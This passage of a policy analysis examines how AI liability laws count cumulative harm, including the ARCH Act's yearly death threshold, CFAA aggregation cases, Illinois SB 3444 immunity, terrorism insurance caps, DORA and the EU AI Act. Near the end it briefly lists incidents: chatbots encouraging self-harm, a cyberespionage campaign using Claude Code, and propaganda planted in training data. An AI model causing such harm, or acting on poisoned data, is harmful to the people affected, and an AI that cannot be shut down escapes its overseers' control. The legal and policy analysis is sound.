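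Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have their own rule. For five years after release, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them. This is milder than the general rule, which has no foreseeability test or end date, although the institute presents it as a responsibility. A court would probably treat the open-weight rule as a limit on the general one, because otherwise it would add nothing.

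The rule is also hard to combine with a yearly count. If derived models cause 60 deaths in the last six months of the five years and 60 more in the following six months, 120 people die within twelve months but only 60 of them within the five-year period, so it isn't clear whether the harm "occurred" within that period. The developer would also struggle to know its total, since it can't see who runs the weights and can't recall them.

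### How the window and the time limit interact

"Any twelve month period" means a rolling window that can start on any day. If a developer's models cause 60 deaths from July to December and 60 more from the following January to June, neither calendar year reaches 100, but the twelve months from July to June total 120.

A death counts toward catastrophic harm if it falls within a twelve-month period, starting on any day, with at least 100 deaths. A death on July 1, 2027 can therefore be combined with deaths as early as July 2026 or as late as June 2028. The victim's family may have to wait nearly a year to learn whether enough other people will die for the strict rule to apply.

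Victims have six years to sue from the date they discovered the injury or reasonably should have, but the bill doesn't define "the injury". Suppose a woman dies on March 1, 2027, and her family knows at once that she had been talking to a chatbot. In 2034 researchers show that the same developer's models caused 100 deaths in 2027. If the injury is her death, the claim expired in March 2033, the year before anyone could prove it existed. If the injury is the catastrophic harm, the six years began only when somebody could reasonably have discovered the total.

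The second reading is better for families, but it means a developer could never be sure its liability for a given year was settled. New evidence about a few old deaths could raise the total from 97 to 100 and revive the claims for all of them. A compromise would start the limitations period at the victim's own discovery or the first public finding that the total had reached 100, whichever came later, with a final cutoff at perhaps ten or twelve years. The bill should also specify whether a death counts toward the total when that victim's own claim has expired. It probably does, since the definition of catastrophic harm doesn't depend on who can still sue.

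### One hundred deaths among 108,000

Showing that a model caused deaths is harder than counting them. Suppose a developer has 1.2 billion weekly users, and they die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, which is close to recent worldwide estimates. About 108,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if the model had no effect. The ARCH Act's threshold of 100 deaths is about 0.1 percent of that baseline, or the number expected roughly every eight hours.

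Chance alone moves the yearly figure by more than the threshold. If the deaths are independent of each other, the standard deviation (the typical size of random variation) is the square root of 108,000, or about 329. Even with a perfect record of every suicide and an exactly known baseline, the model would have to cause about 650 extra deaths before the total stood out clearly from an ordinary year. The baseline is also uncertain, because users are not a random sample of the world's population. Raising the assumed rate from 9 to 9.1 per 100,000 adds 1,200 deaths to it, twelve times the threshold.

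The table applies the same rate to developers of different sizes.

| Weekly users | Suicides expected anyway, per year | 100 deaths as a share of these | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 108 | 93% | 10 |
| 12 million | 1,080 | 9% | 33 |
| 120 million | 10,800 | 0.9% | 104 |
| 1.2 billion | 108,000 | 0.09% | 329 |

For a developer with 1.2 million users, 100 extra deaths would nearly double the number of suicides, which would be easy to detect. For the largest developer, the same 100 deaths could not be detected in the statistics, even though its number of users makes a fixed total easiest to reach. Counting deaths in only one state would make them easier to detect. With 10 million users in a state, the baseline would be 900 deaths and the standard deviation 30, so 100 extra deaths would be obvious, but the model would need to be far more dangerous to cause that many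 among fewer users.

Without statistics, courts would have to examine deaths one at a time, relying mostly on conversation logs. That works if a chatbot gave a user detailed encouragement on the night he died. But if reviewers examined all 108,000 deaths and wrongly blamed the model in one case per thousand, they would wrongly attribute 108 deaths to it, enough to cross the threshold. Reviewers would look mostly at suspicious cases, which would reduce these errors but miss deaths that left no obvious trace.

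The same model may also talk some people out of suicide. The ARCH Act counts the deaths a model causes and doesn't subtract those it prevents. This is normal in tort law, where a surgeon can't escape liability for one patient by pointing to the others he saved. A developer could therefore reduce the total number of suicides among its users and still owe $1 billion.

The yearly count works well for causes of death that are otherwise rare, such as the bioweapon in the institute's summary, but badly for common ones such as suicide. Almost nobody dies of nerve agent or engineered smallpox in a normal year, so 100 such deaths would be unmistakable even if they happened in ten places over eleven months. The summary doesn't give a reason for the twelve-month window, but its examples are all sudden disasters, so the institute may have had rare causes in mind.

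### Objections to the liability rule

Published criticism of the ARCH Act by name seems scarce, but the debate over strict liability for AI is much older than the bill. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence, which makes developers pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. He argues partly that negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders than strict liability does. A jury deciding whether a developer was negligent could consider the suicides that its chatbot prevented, but a jury applying the ARCH Act could not.

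Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. A cumulative threshold makes this worse. If the threshold is 100 deaths and a developer knows of 90, every internal study that links its models to another death brings it closer to paying for all of them, and if it stops investigating, it may never learn that the threshold has been reached. The warning applies to tort liability in general, including negligence, so it isn't a reason to prefer negligence. It supports combining any yearly total with a duty to investigate, or with a rule that courts presume causation when a developer has failed to keep the relevant records. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating risks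 properly before harm occurs.

Supporters of strict liability might object that a threshold of 100 deaths is too high. If developing frontier models is as dangerous as blasting, the first victim should be able to recover without proving fault. Porcaro's version of strict liability has no minimum amount, and he imagines a court applying it to a data breach or a scam. He would also hold the model's user and hosting provider jointly liable, whereas the ARCH Act would exempt both. Earlier, Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for less capable ones, so the standard depended on a model's capability rather than the number of victims.

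New Jersey legislators are considering a bill with no harm threshold. According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. An Assembly committee approved the bill on October 19, 2026, but neither house has passed it. Such a law would not need a period for counting injuries or rules for grouping them. However, it would expose a business to liability for merely putting a chatbot on its website, and each family would still have to show that the chatbot caused the injury.

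The best argument for the ARCH Act's threshold is probably practical. It limits an unusually harsh rule to a few companies and to harm too large for victims and insurers to absorb, and it leaves other cases to ordinary law. That makes the bill easier to pass, but it also makes every dispute described above center on one number. Federal law might also prevent a state that adopted the threshold from enforcing it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

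### A yearly total in computer crime law

Courts have already had to interpret a one-year total in hacking cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), the main federal law against hacking, raises the maximum sentence for some offenses if the hacking causes at least $5,000 of loss to one or more people "during any 1-year period" or damages ten or more computers in a year. For example, the maximum prison term for recklessly damaging a computer rises from one year to five if either condition is met.

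A victim can bring a civil case only if the hacking met the same $5,000 loss threshold or involved one of a few other serious harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public health. Only prosecutors can rely on the ten-computer test.

In 2001, web users brought a class action in a federal court in New York against DoubleClick, an advertising company that had placed cookies, small tracking files, on their computers. Buchwald (2001), in *In re DoubleClick Inc. Privacy Litigation*, held that losses could be added across victims and over time only if they came from a single act. The claim failed because each access to a cookie on a user's computer was a separate act, and none caused losses near the required $5,000. A court reached much the same result in a case against Avenue A, another advertising company, according to Internet Library, a collection of internet law decisions.

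The law at the time already referred to loss "aggregating at least $5000" over any one-year period to "one or more individuals". Although Congress had set a yearly total, judges still interpreted it as something close to a single-incident requirement.

Three years later, the federal appeals court for the western states disagreed and allowed losses from separate acts to be added together. Creative Computing ran a website that matched truckers with loads. A rival, Getloaded, repeatedly entered restricted parts of the site and examined its code and customer information. Getloaded argued that no single intrusion had cost $5,000, but Kleinfeld (2004), writing for the court in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com*, rejected the argument. According to Stanford CIS (2004), the court found that the law required only that losses reach $5,000 over a year, and noted that under Getloaded's reading a hacker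 could escape liability by making thousands of intrusions costing $4,999 each.

The two rulings conflict on whether separate acts can be combined, but their facts were different. Creative Computing was one victim of many acts by one intruder, while the DoubleClick users were many victims who each lost a tiny amount from separate acts. If one company suffers ten intrusions at $600 each, *Getloaded* allows a total of $6,000. If 10,000 people each lose $1 from a separate cookie, *Getloaded* doesn't clearly settle whether those losses can be added up to $10,000.

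Congress rewrote the provision in October 2001 without fully answering this. The current text lets the federal government add losses from "a related course of conduct" that affects other computers, but only in proceedings that it brings. A court could infer that private plaintiffs can't do the same. Mintz (2011), a law firm, reported that the court in *Bose v. Interclick*, another New York case about tracking files, held in 2011 that the law did not let class members combine their injuries to reach $5,000. The court added that the plaintiff had not alleged enough loss even if class members could combine their injuries, so her claim under this law might have failed anyway. It let her continue under a New York consumer law that doesn't require financial loss.

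The hacking cases offer little help with attribution in AI law, since a hacker commits every act in the total and usually knows about them, whereas a developer's total depends on what millions of strangers do with its models. The cases are more useful on wording, because they show that setting a counting window doesn't establish which acts or victims to count together.

The ARCH Act's provision on deaths largely avoids this problem, because "cumulative operation" can hardly mean a single act and the text makes the developer the link between deaths. The property provision has no such wording, and its phrase "in the aggregate over any twelve (12) month period" is very close to the language on which the DoubleClick plaintiffs lost. A court that followed that ruling could require a single act to cause $1 billion of damage over a year. To prevent this, a drafter should state that damage counts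 toward the total even if it comes from separate acts, harms different people and involves different models from the same developer.

The ten-computer test measures small harms by the number of machines affected instead of the value of the damage. A law on AI-assisted fraud could similarly set its threshold at 10,000 victims, so that nobody would have to calculate each victim's exact loss.

The separate rule for the government could also help a single plaintiff under the ARCH Act. The Attorney General can collect evidence about 100 deaths more easily than one family can. A state could let its Attorney General prove the yearly total once, and each family would then have to prove only that the developer's model caused its own loss.

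## Annual caps and liability shields

A law can use total harm to limit a developer's liability as well as to trigger it. The ARCH Act makes a developer strictly liable once its models have caused 100 deaths in a year, whereas a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported could have shielded a developer entirely from negligence liability when its model had caused 100 deaths. Legislators can also set an aggregate cap, which limits what all victims together can collect for harm in a given period. The federal terrorism insurance program has a yearly cap of $100 billion, and its rules illustrate the questions legislators would have to settle in capping AI liability.

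### Immunity for critical harms in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill defines critical harm as harm in which a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

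A developer would not be liable for critical harms if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause them intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report at release.

A merely negligent developer would therefore keep its immunity. Suppose engineers carelessly switch off a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and a user then kills 100 people. The families could not recover damages from the company unless it knew of the danger and disregarded it. This might be true even if the protocol required the filter, because the bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol only "prior to the release".

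The bill also offers alternatives to the publication conditions. A developer that has produced a similar protocol can agree to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements, or let a federal agency study its models. The bill would then treat the developer as having complied with the whole subsection, including the condition on intent and recklessness. A reckless developer could therefore argue that it is protected, though a court would probably reject that argument.

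Developers could also qualify for immunity by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so Illinois might have granted them immunity for doing what they had to do anyway. This undercuts the bargain's main attraction, which is that immunity rewards developers for disclosing their safety practices.

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that senators heard at a subcommittee hearing in April that the bill was an OpenAI initiative. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Quartz, 2026) and called for a federal framework. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, warned that companies might leave a state with unusual rules. Both concerns support uniform rules, but a uniform rule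 could also hold developers liable for negligence. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the same hearing that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, one of the dangers the immunity would have covered.

Legal scholars objected mainly to the bill's fault standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove in AI cases (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261, the Illinois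 bill with a single-incident clause.

SB 3444 set no penalties, although OpenAI told CBS News that it wanted state safety frameworks to carry penalties similar to those in California and New York (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*).

SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows three deadline extensions before the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

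### Why counting more harm protects more developers

SB 3444 does not specify whether harm must come from a single incident or over what period harms are counted. These omissions might help potential victims in a law that imposed a duty to prevent harm, because a developer would have to plan for the total, but in a law that grants immunity they might leave victims without compensation.

Suppose a model's agents commit ten separate crimes over two years, each killing 12 people. The developer was negligent but not reckless, and it published everything the bill required. If a court counts each crime separately, none reaches 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the families of all 120 victims can sue for negligence. If the court adds the crimes together, the developer is immune from those claims.

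The same thing happens with the 60,000 frauds of $20,000 each, if agents run them without human intervention. Stolen money probably counts as damage to "rights in property". Each fraud is far too small for the immunity to apply, but if the losses are added together, they total $1.2 billion and the victims lose their negligence claims against the developer. Victims of frauds that people direct would probably keep their claims, since a person was meaningfully involved.

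Other changes to the definition also affect developers in opposite ways depending on whether it is used in a duty or an immunity. A lower amount or a looser causal link broadens both a duty and an immunity. Restarting the count with each new model keeps the total low, which lets a developer avoid a duty but preserves victims' claims when the definition is used in an immunity.

SB 3444 would also reverse the parties' arguments about the number of victims. A developer fighting a penalty for catastrophic harm wants to show that its model caused few deaths. A developer seeking immunity under SB 3444 would want to prove that its model caused at least 100, and the family suing it would have to argue that the model had hurt fewer people. If damages average $10 million per death, a negligent developer would owe $990 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. Families would therefore have good reason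 to sue quickly, before the total reached 100.

A court might avoid this result by reading the immunity narrowly, since judges are often reluctant to conclude that a legislature took away ordinary rights to sue without clearly saying so. The developer would answer that other states wrote "single incident" into their laws and Illinois could have done the same. A drafter can prevent the dispute by defining the risks that a protocol must address separately from the harms covered by immunity. SB 3444 used "critical harm" for both, so any change to the counting rule would have expanded or shrunk both at once. A law could instead require developers to plan for yearly totals but limit any immunity to a single incident.

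### Single acts and yearly totals in terrorism insurance

Terrorism insurance already combines a single-incident test with yearly totals. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $45 billion, and many then raised their prices sharply or stopped covering terrorism. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to have the federal government share future losses. The House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) reprints the current law, which uses three amounts.

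| Amount | What must exceed it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Insured losses from one act | The Treasury Secretary may certify the act as terrorism |
| $200 million | Insured losses from certified acts in a calendar year | The government shares insurers' losses |
| $100 billion | Total insured losses in a calendar year | The government pays nothing toward the excess |

If fifty bombings each cost insurers $4.9 million, the Secretary could not certify any of them, and the government would pay nothing toward the $245 million total. If each cost $6 million instead, for a total of $300 million, the Secretary could certify them all. The $5 million floor spares officials from investigating every small attack, while losses from medium-sized attacks still add up toward the yearly trigger.

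An AI law could copy this by counting only incidents above, say, $1 million toward a yearly total of $1 billion. That would make records much easier to keep, but it would exclude every $20,000 fraud, the kind of harm a cumulative law is supposed to catch.

The program's calendar year can put a December loss and a January loss in different periods, unlike the ARCH Act's rolling window. The fixed year is less arbitrary for a cap, because dividing a limited sum among claims requires assigning each claim to one period. Under a rolling cap, each claim would fall into many overlapping periods.

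Even after the yearly total passes $200 million, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $700 million of losses would pay a $200 million deductible plus $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

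If a year's insured losses exceed $100 billion, neither the federal government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to cover the excess, and the Treasury determines what share of the losses each insurer must pay. With $125 billion of insured losses, policyholders would recover about 80 percent on average and bear the other $25 billion themselves. Insurers must tell customers about the cap when they sell or renew a policy. No certified attack has ever triggered the program, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, so the reduction rule has never been applied.

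Congress is now renewing the program, which expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, 2026, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). Its bill would raise the certification floor from $5 million to $10 million for acts from 2029 onward. It would also stop the Secretary from certifying an act more than 90 days after announcing a review, which gives policyholders a quicker answer but leaves less time to discover slow-moving damage. The Senate passed its own extension on September 28. The chambers disagree about some of the thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*) and must agree on one text before the renewal can become law.

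### Why cyber losses fit the program badly

The Treasury clarified in 2021 that the program can cover terrorism losses under eligible cyber insurance policies. But *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives three reasons why the Secretary might be unable to certify a cyberattack as an act of terrorism. Stealing data or disrupting computers may not be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. Criminals who want a ransom may not be trying to coerce the population or influence the government. And the damage may occur abroad, for example on an American company's overseas server.

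The earlier example of agents attacking 300 hospitals shows how these limits combine. The attacks cost $1.2 billion in total, six times the yearly trigger, but each costs only $4 million. Unless the Secretary treated several of them as one act, none could exceed even the current certification floor. Grouping the attacks would not help if the attackers only wanted money. No court can review the Secretary's decision, so hospitals that disagreed with the grouping could not appeal. This avoids years of litigation over what counts as one act, but it leaves the final decision to a politically appointed official.

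In 2022 GAO recommended that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks call for a separate federal insurance program. As of April 2025, the Treasury had not said when it would finish the assessment. A new program might cover AI-run attacks on hospitals, but GAO is concerned with critical infrastructure, and the existing terrorism program covers only commercial insurance and excludes theft policies, so neither offers much to a household that loses $20,000 to a voice-cloning scam.

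### Dividing $1 billion among $1.5 billion of claims

Suppose a law caps each developer's liability at $1 billion a year, and 1,500 people each prove losses of $1 million against one developer in the same year. Pro rata payment gives each claimant the same fraction of their loss, in this case two thirds, or about $667,000. First-come payment gives the first 1,000 claimants everything they lost and the last 500 nothing.

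First-come payment is simple and gets money to early claimants quickly, but it favors people with good lawyers and obvious injuries. A victim of identity theft by an AI agent may discover the loss a year later and need another year to learn which model the agent used. Pro rata payment treats these people more fairly, but only if somebody knows the total claims before paying.

Latent harm, which appears or becomes traceable only later, makes this difficult. Suppose 500 more people discover in the third year that the same agents took $1 million from each of them. The total is now $2 billion, so the correct fraction was one half. If the developer has already paid two thirds of the first 1,500 claims, none of the $1 billion is left for the 500 new claimants.

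| Payment rule | First 1,000 claimants | Next 500 | Last 500, discovered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pro rata among known claims | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Half now, the rest held back | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Holding back money protects late claimants but delays payment to people who may need it urgently. If nobody else files a claim, the $250 million held back can raise everyone's share from half to two thirds. A law would need a date for that final payment and a rule for later claims. It would also have to assign losses to the year the harm occurred. Otherwise, a lawyer could get a client a larger share by waiting to file in a year with fewer claims.

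A cap doesn't guarantee that the developer can pay the capped amount. If the developer in this example has only $600 million in assets and insurance, the original 1,500 claimants receive 40 percent of their claims, even if the statute permits more. Insolvency works as an unofficial cap, and a small developer may run out of money before it reaches the statutory one. A legislature that wants victims to receive $1 billion has to require insurance or reserves of that size.

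### Incentives above the cap

A cap also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the largest losses. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut a year's losses from $1.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Victims would lose $400 million less, but the developer would still pay the $1 billion cap, so its only gains from the safeguard would be a better reputation and perhaps less trouble with regulators. If claims reach the cap in August, the developer can save money by postponing an expensive repair until January, when the cap resets.

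Adding incidents together makes this problem worse, much as it does with an immunity. Three unrelated disasters costing $1 billion each would produce $3 billion of liability under a $1 billion cap per incident, but only $1 billion under a $1 billion yearly cap. For the 60,000 frauds, a per-incident cap would never apply, but the yearly cap would reduce what victims could recover by $200 million.

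GAO raises a related concern that companies may take more risks if they expect federal cyber insurance to help with their losses. It describes tying assistance to cybersecurity requirements as one option. An AI law could similarly remove the cap if a developer failed to maintain specified safeguards. It could also make the developer pay part of every dollar above the cap, as insurers do above their deductible in the terrorism program. At 20 percent, the developer with $1.5 billion of claims would pay $1.1 billion, and the safeguard would save it $80 million, more than the $50 million expense.

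### Making other developers pay the remainder

Victims would still need somebody to pay the other $400 million. Under one proposal, shared residual liability, frontier developers would jointly cover losses beyond one company's means. American nuclear law has a similar arrangement. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all reactors contribute, up to a limit. The terrorism program also spreads some costs after an attack. In some cases the Treasury must recover federal payments through surcharges on commercial policyholders, most of whom would have had no connection with the attack.

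If a developer has $600 million and faces $1.5 billion in claims, nine other companies could cover the missing $900 million by paying $100 million each. If the law limited each contribution to $75 million, victims would receive $1.275 billion, or 85 percent of their claims. Equal contributions would be hard on smaller companies, so a legislature might base them on revenue instead.

The pool would make careful developers pay for a careless rival, which they would understandably resent, whereas the ARCH Act's joint liability reaches only companies that helped develop the model. But the prospect of paying would give developers a reason to demand audits of each other and to report dangerous practices, which they are better placed than most regulators to recognize. They might also use shared standards to keep new competitors out. The pool wouldn't necessarily make the responsible company less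 careful, as long as that company had to exhaust its own assets first. It would pay victims who would otherwise be left with a claim against a bankrupt firm.

Bankruptcy can take years, so the pool would work faster if it began at a fixed amount, such as $1 billion. If that amount applied to each incident, the pool would never pay for the frauds, even if the developer went bankrupt and victims had valid claims for all $1.2 billion. If it applied to the year's total, the pool would begin paying after about ten months of frauds, so adding incidents together would help the victims in this case.

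## Grouping recurring incidents that share a cause

Any law that adds incidents together, whether to apply a cap, open a compensation pool or trigger a report, needs a rule for which ones to group. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems, already has one. Since January 2025, several small failures with the same cause can count as one major incident.

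### The EU's rule for financial firms

The test is in Article 8(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

- they occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- they collectively meet the ordinary criteria for a major incident.

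Under the ordinary criteria, an incident must affect a critical service. It must also either involve malicious access that may lead to data loss or meet at least two of the thresholds for clients and transactions, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data loss and cost.

Suppose a flaw in a bank's login software causes three outages of its payment app, in January, March and May. The app has 2 million clients. Each outage locks out a different 40,000 of them for 50 minutes and costs the bank €40,000. The outages don't meet any of the other thresholds, even when combined.

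| | Each outage | First two | All three | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Downtime | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 150 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Cost to the bank | €40,000 | €80,000 | €120,000 | More than €100,000 |

After the third outage, the combined figures exceed three thresholds. Two are enough to make the incident major, so the bank must report it. If every outage had hit the same 40,000 clients, the bank could argue for counting those clients only once, because the regulation doesn't explain how to combine the figures. It would still have to report, since downtime and cost would exceed their thresholds.

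The six-month window can be read in two ways. If the three outages came in January, May and September, consecutive outages would be four months apart, but the first and last would be eight months apart. A bank that adds up only the incidents within a single six-month period would never count more than two, and would report nothing. A supervisor could argue that all three count, because the outages did occur "at least twice within 6 months". An AI law could specify in one sentence which reading applies.

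Firms must check for recurring incidents every month, although microenterprises and certain other firms are exempt. When harm accumulates slowly, the reporting deadline can run from the day the firm finds that the total has become major. Firms must notify their supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, according to the three European Supervisory Authorities for finance in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) requires firms to report recurring incidents in aggregated form, so they don't have to file a separate report for each one.

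The Commission adopted the rule because repeated failures from one cause can reveal weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risk. On this reasoning, the total harm matters partly because it shows that the firm failed to fix the flaw after the first outage.

An earlier draft, the ESAs' *CP Draft RTS on classification of ICT incidents* (2023), would have grouped incidents only if they shared the same apparent root cause, nature and impact. If a faulty update blocked logins in January and duplicated payments in March, the draft would probably have counted the two incidents separately, but the final rule lets a firm add them together. The broader final rule is a better template for AI, because one weakness in a model can lead to very different harms.

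The rule would still need a large change to cover AI-assisted fraud. DORA's cost threshold counts the firm's own costs, including any compensation it pays to customers, but not losses that customers bear. The 60,000 frauds that cost victims $1.2 billion might cost the developer nothing, so an AI version of the rule would have to count the victims' losses instead.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies a similar test to cloud services, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, but it treats recurring incidents as significant only if they cause enough financial loss. Ten short outages that inconvenienced millions of people wouldn't qualify without that loss.

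It's hard to tell how much difference DORA's recurrence rule makes. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, but the ESAs give no separate figure for recurring ones. Their report does show how hard it is to collect reliable figures to aggregate. Firms left the cost field blank for about 15 percent of major incidents and reported no costs for almost 40 percent, which the ESAs think may partly reflect incorrect reporting. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. Banks have had to report major payment incidents since 2018, and an outage at least leaves records in their own systems. AI developers would have less practice at reporting and would have to count harm to people outside the company.

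### Incidents and infringements in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no comparable rule. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Its definition of that term refers to effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain" but gives no number of people or amount of money. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the Act recognizes such effects but provides no way to detect the patterns they form.

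The Act's reporting duties depend mainly on the term "serious incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the definition, which is framed around "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system. The event must cause one of these harms, at least indirectly:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
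- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't define "incident". The Commission cites a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that includes a "series of events", but the Act doesn't contain those words.

The singular wording matters less here than in SB 53 because the thresholds are much lower, and one death is enough. If 60 users kill or seriously injure themselves after a chatbot encourages them to, a developer covered by the Act could have 60 serious incidents to report, with no need to add them up to reach a threshold. The regulator would still have to notice that the 60 reports involve the same problem.

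Small financial losses are harder to classify under the draft guidance. It measures harm to property partly by whether the owner can still use it, and suggests a minimum of 5 percent of the property's purchase price, which makes little sense for stolen money. But it also considers the effect on a person's livelihood, so a $20,000 fraud against a poor household might qualify. In any case, the draft guidance applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and expressly excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

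The Commission comes closest to counting patterns in its draft's treatment of fundamental rights. An infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Presumably a thousand unfair rejections by the same system could be reportable even though a single one would not be, but the draft doesn't specify how many are enough. The Commission added the scale requirement to keep minor cases away from regulators, whereas under DORA's recurrence rule, scale brings in cases that would otherwise be too small.

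"Widespread infringement" sounds like a cumulative threshold, but the definition counts EU member states, not people. An infringement can qualify in either of two ways:

- It harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based.
- It has common features, such as the same unlawful practice, and the same operator commits it at the same time in at least three member states.

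The second version has a real grouping rule, based on practice, operator and timing. However, it could miss a practice that harms a million people in one large country and include one that harms a few hundred people in each of three small countries.

The Commission reads the Act as requiring a widespread infringement to be a serious incident in its own right, so the term doesn't combine small harms into a reportable incident. It only shortens the deadline for a report the provider already owes, from 15 days to two.

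Developers of general-purpose models can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Gomez and colleagues note that the code allows a report when the model's causal role is only reasonably likely or, for a death, only suspected. This makes it easier to attribute harm to a model but doesn't change how harm is counted. EU rules also require reports to include patterns detected by the developer after release that relate to a serious incident. A developer that has seen thousands of small harms but no serious incident would therefore have no report in which to include the pattern.

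### Testing a grouping rule on ten AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, designed a grouping rule specifically for AI. Their framework is meant to determine when an incident calls for an international response, such as warning other governments or coordinating containment. A mistaken warning does little harm, so their rule can group incidents more freely than a law with heavy penalties could.

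They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, arranged as a flowchart. The first two establish whether AI was a causal factor and whether the system is in scope. The third escalates an incident immediately if a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or if the developer can't confirm it can intervene or shut a system down.

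Under the fourth criterion, if an incident shares a root cause with an earlier one and both fall within a set period, the assessor treats them as a cluster and adds up their harm. The fifth escalates any incident or cluster whose harm reaches Level 4, "Severe", on a five-level scale. The last three cover harm spreading across borders, irreversible harm with consequences abroad, and near misses, which lead only to an alert.

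A root cause can be of three kinds, each with its own counting window:

| Kind of root cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model, dataset or software component | About 30 days |
| Contextual | The same way of using AI, or the same affected group | About 60 days |
| Capability | The same behavior in different models, such as excessive agreement with users | About 90 days |

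The windows are longer for patterns that are harder to notice. Gomez and colleagues cite DORA as a precedent, although they describe its shared cause and six-month window as alternatives, when the regulation requires both. Their own windows are much shorter, with a maximum of 90 days. If the 60,000 frauds were spread evenly over the year, they would cost about $99 million in 30 days and $296 million in 90, so the longest window would cover only about a quarter of the year's losses. If 60 users harmed themselves over a year, a 90-day window would include about 15 of them. The framework would therefore detect sudden surges of harm much better than steady harm, unless each new case could extend the cluster indefinitely.

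Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten documented incidents, changing details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change. They escalated five:

- a state-sponsored cyberespionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code;
- the mass creation of sexualized deepfakes with xAI's Grok;
- psychological harm among users of several companies' chatbots;
- a group of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence;
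- a network of Russian propaganda sites that planted false stories in AI training data.

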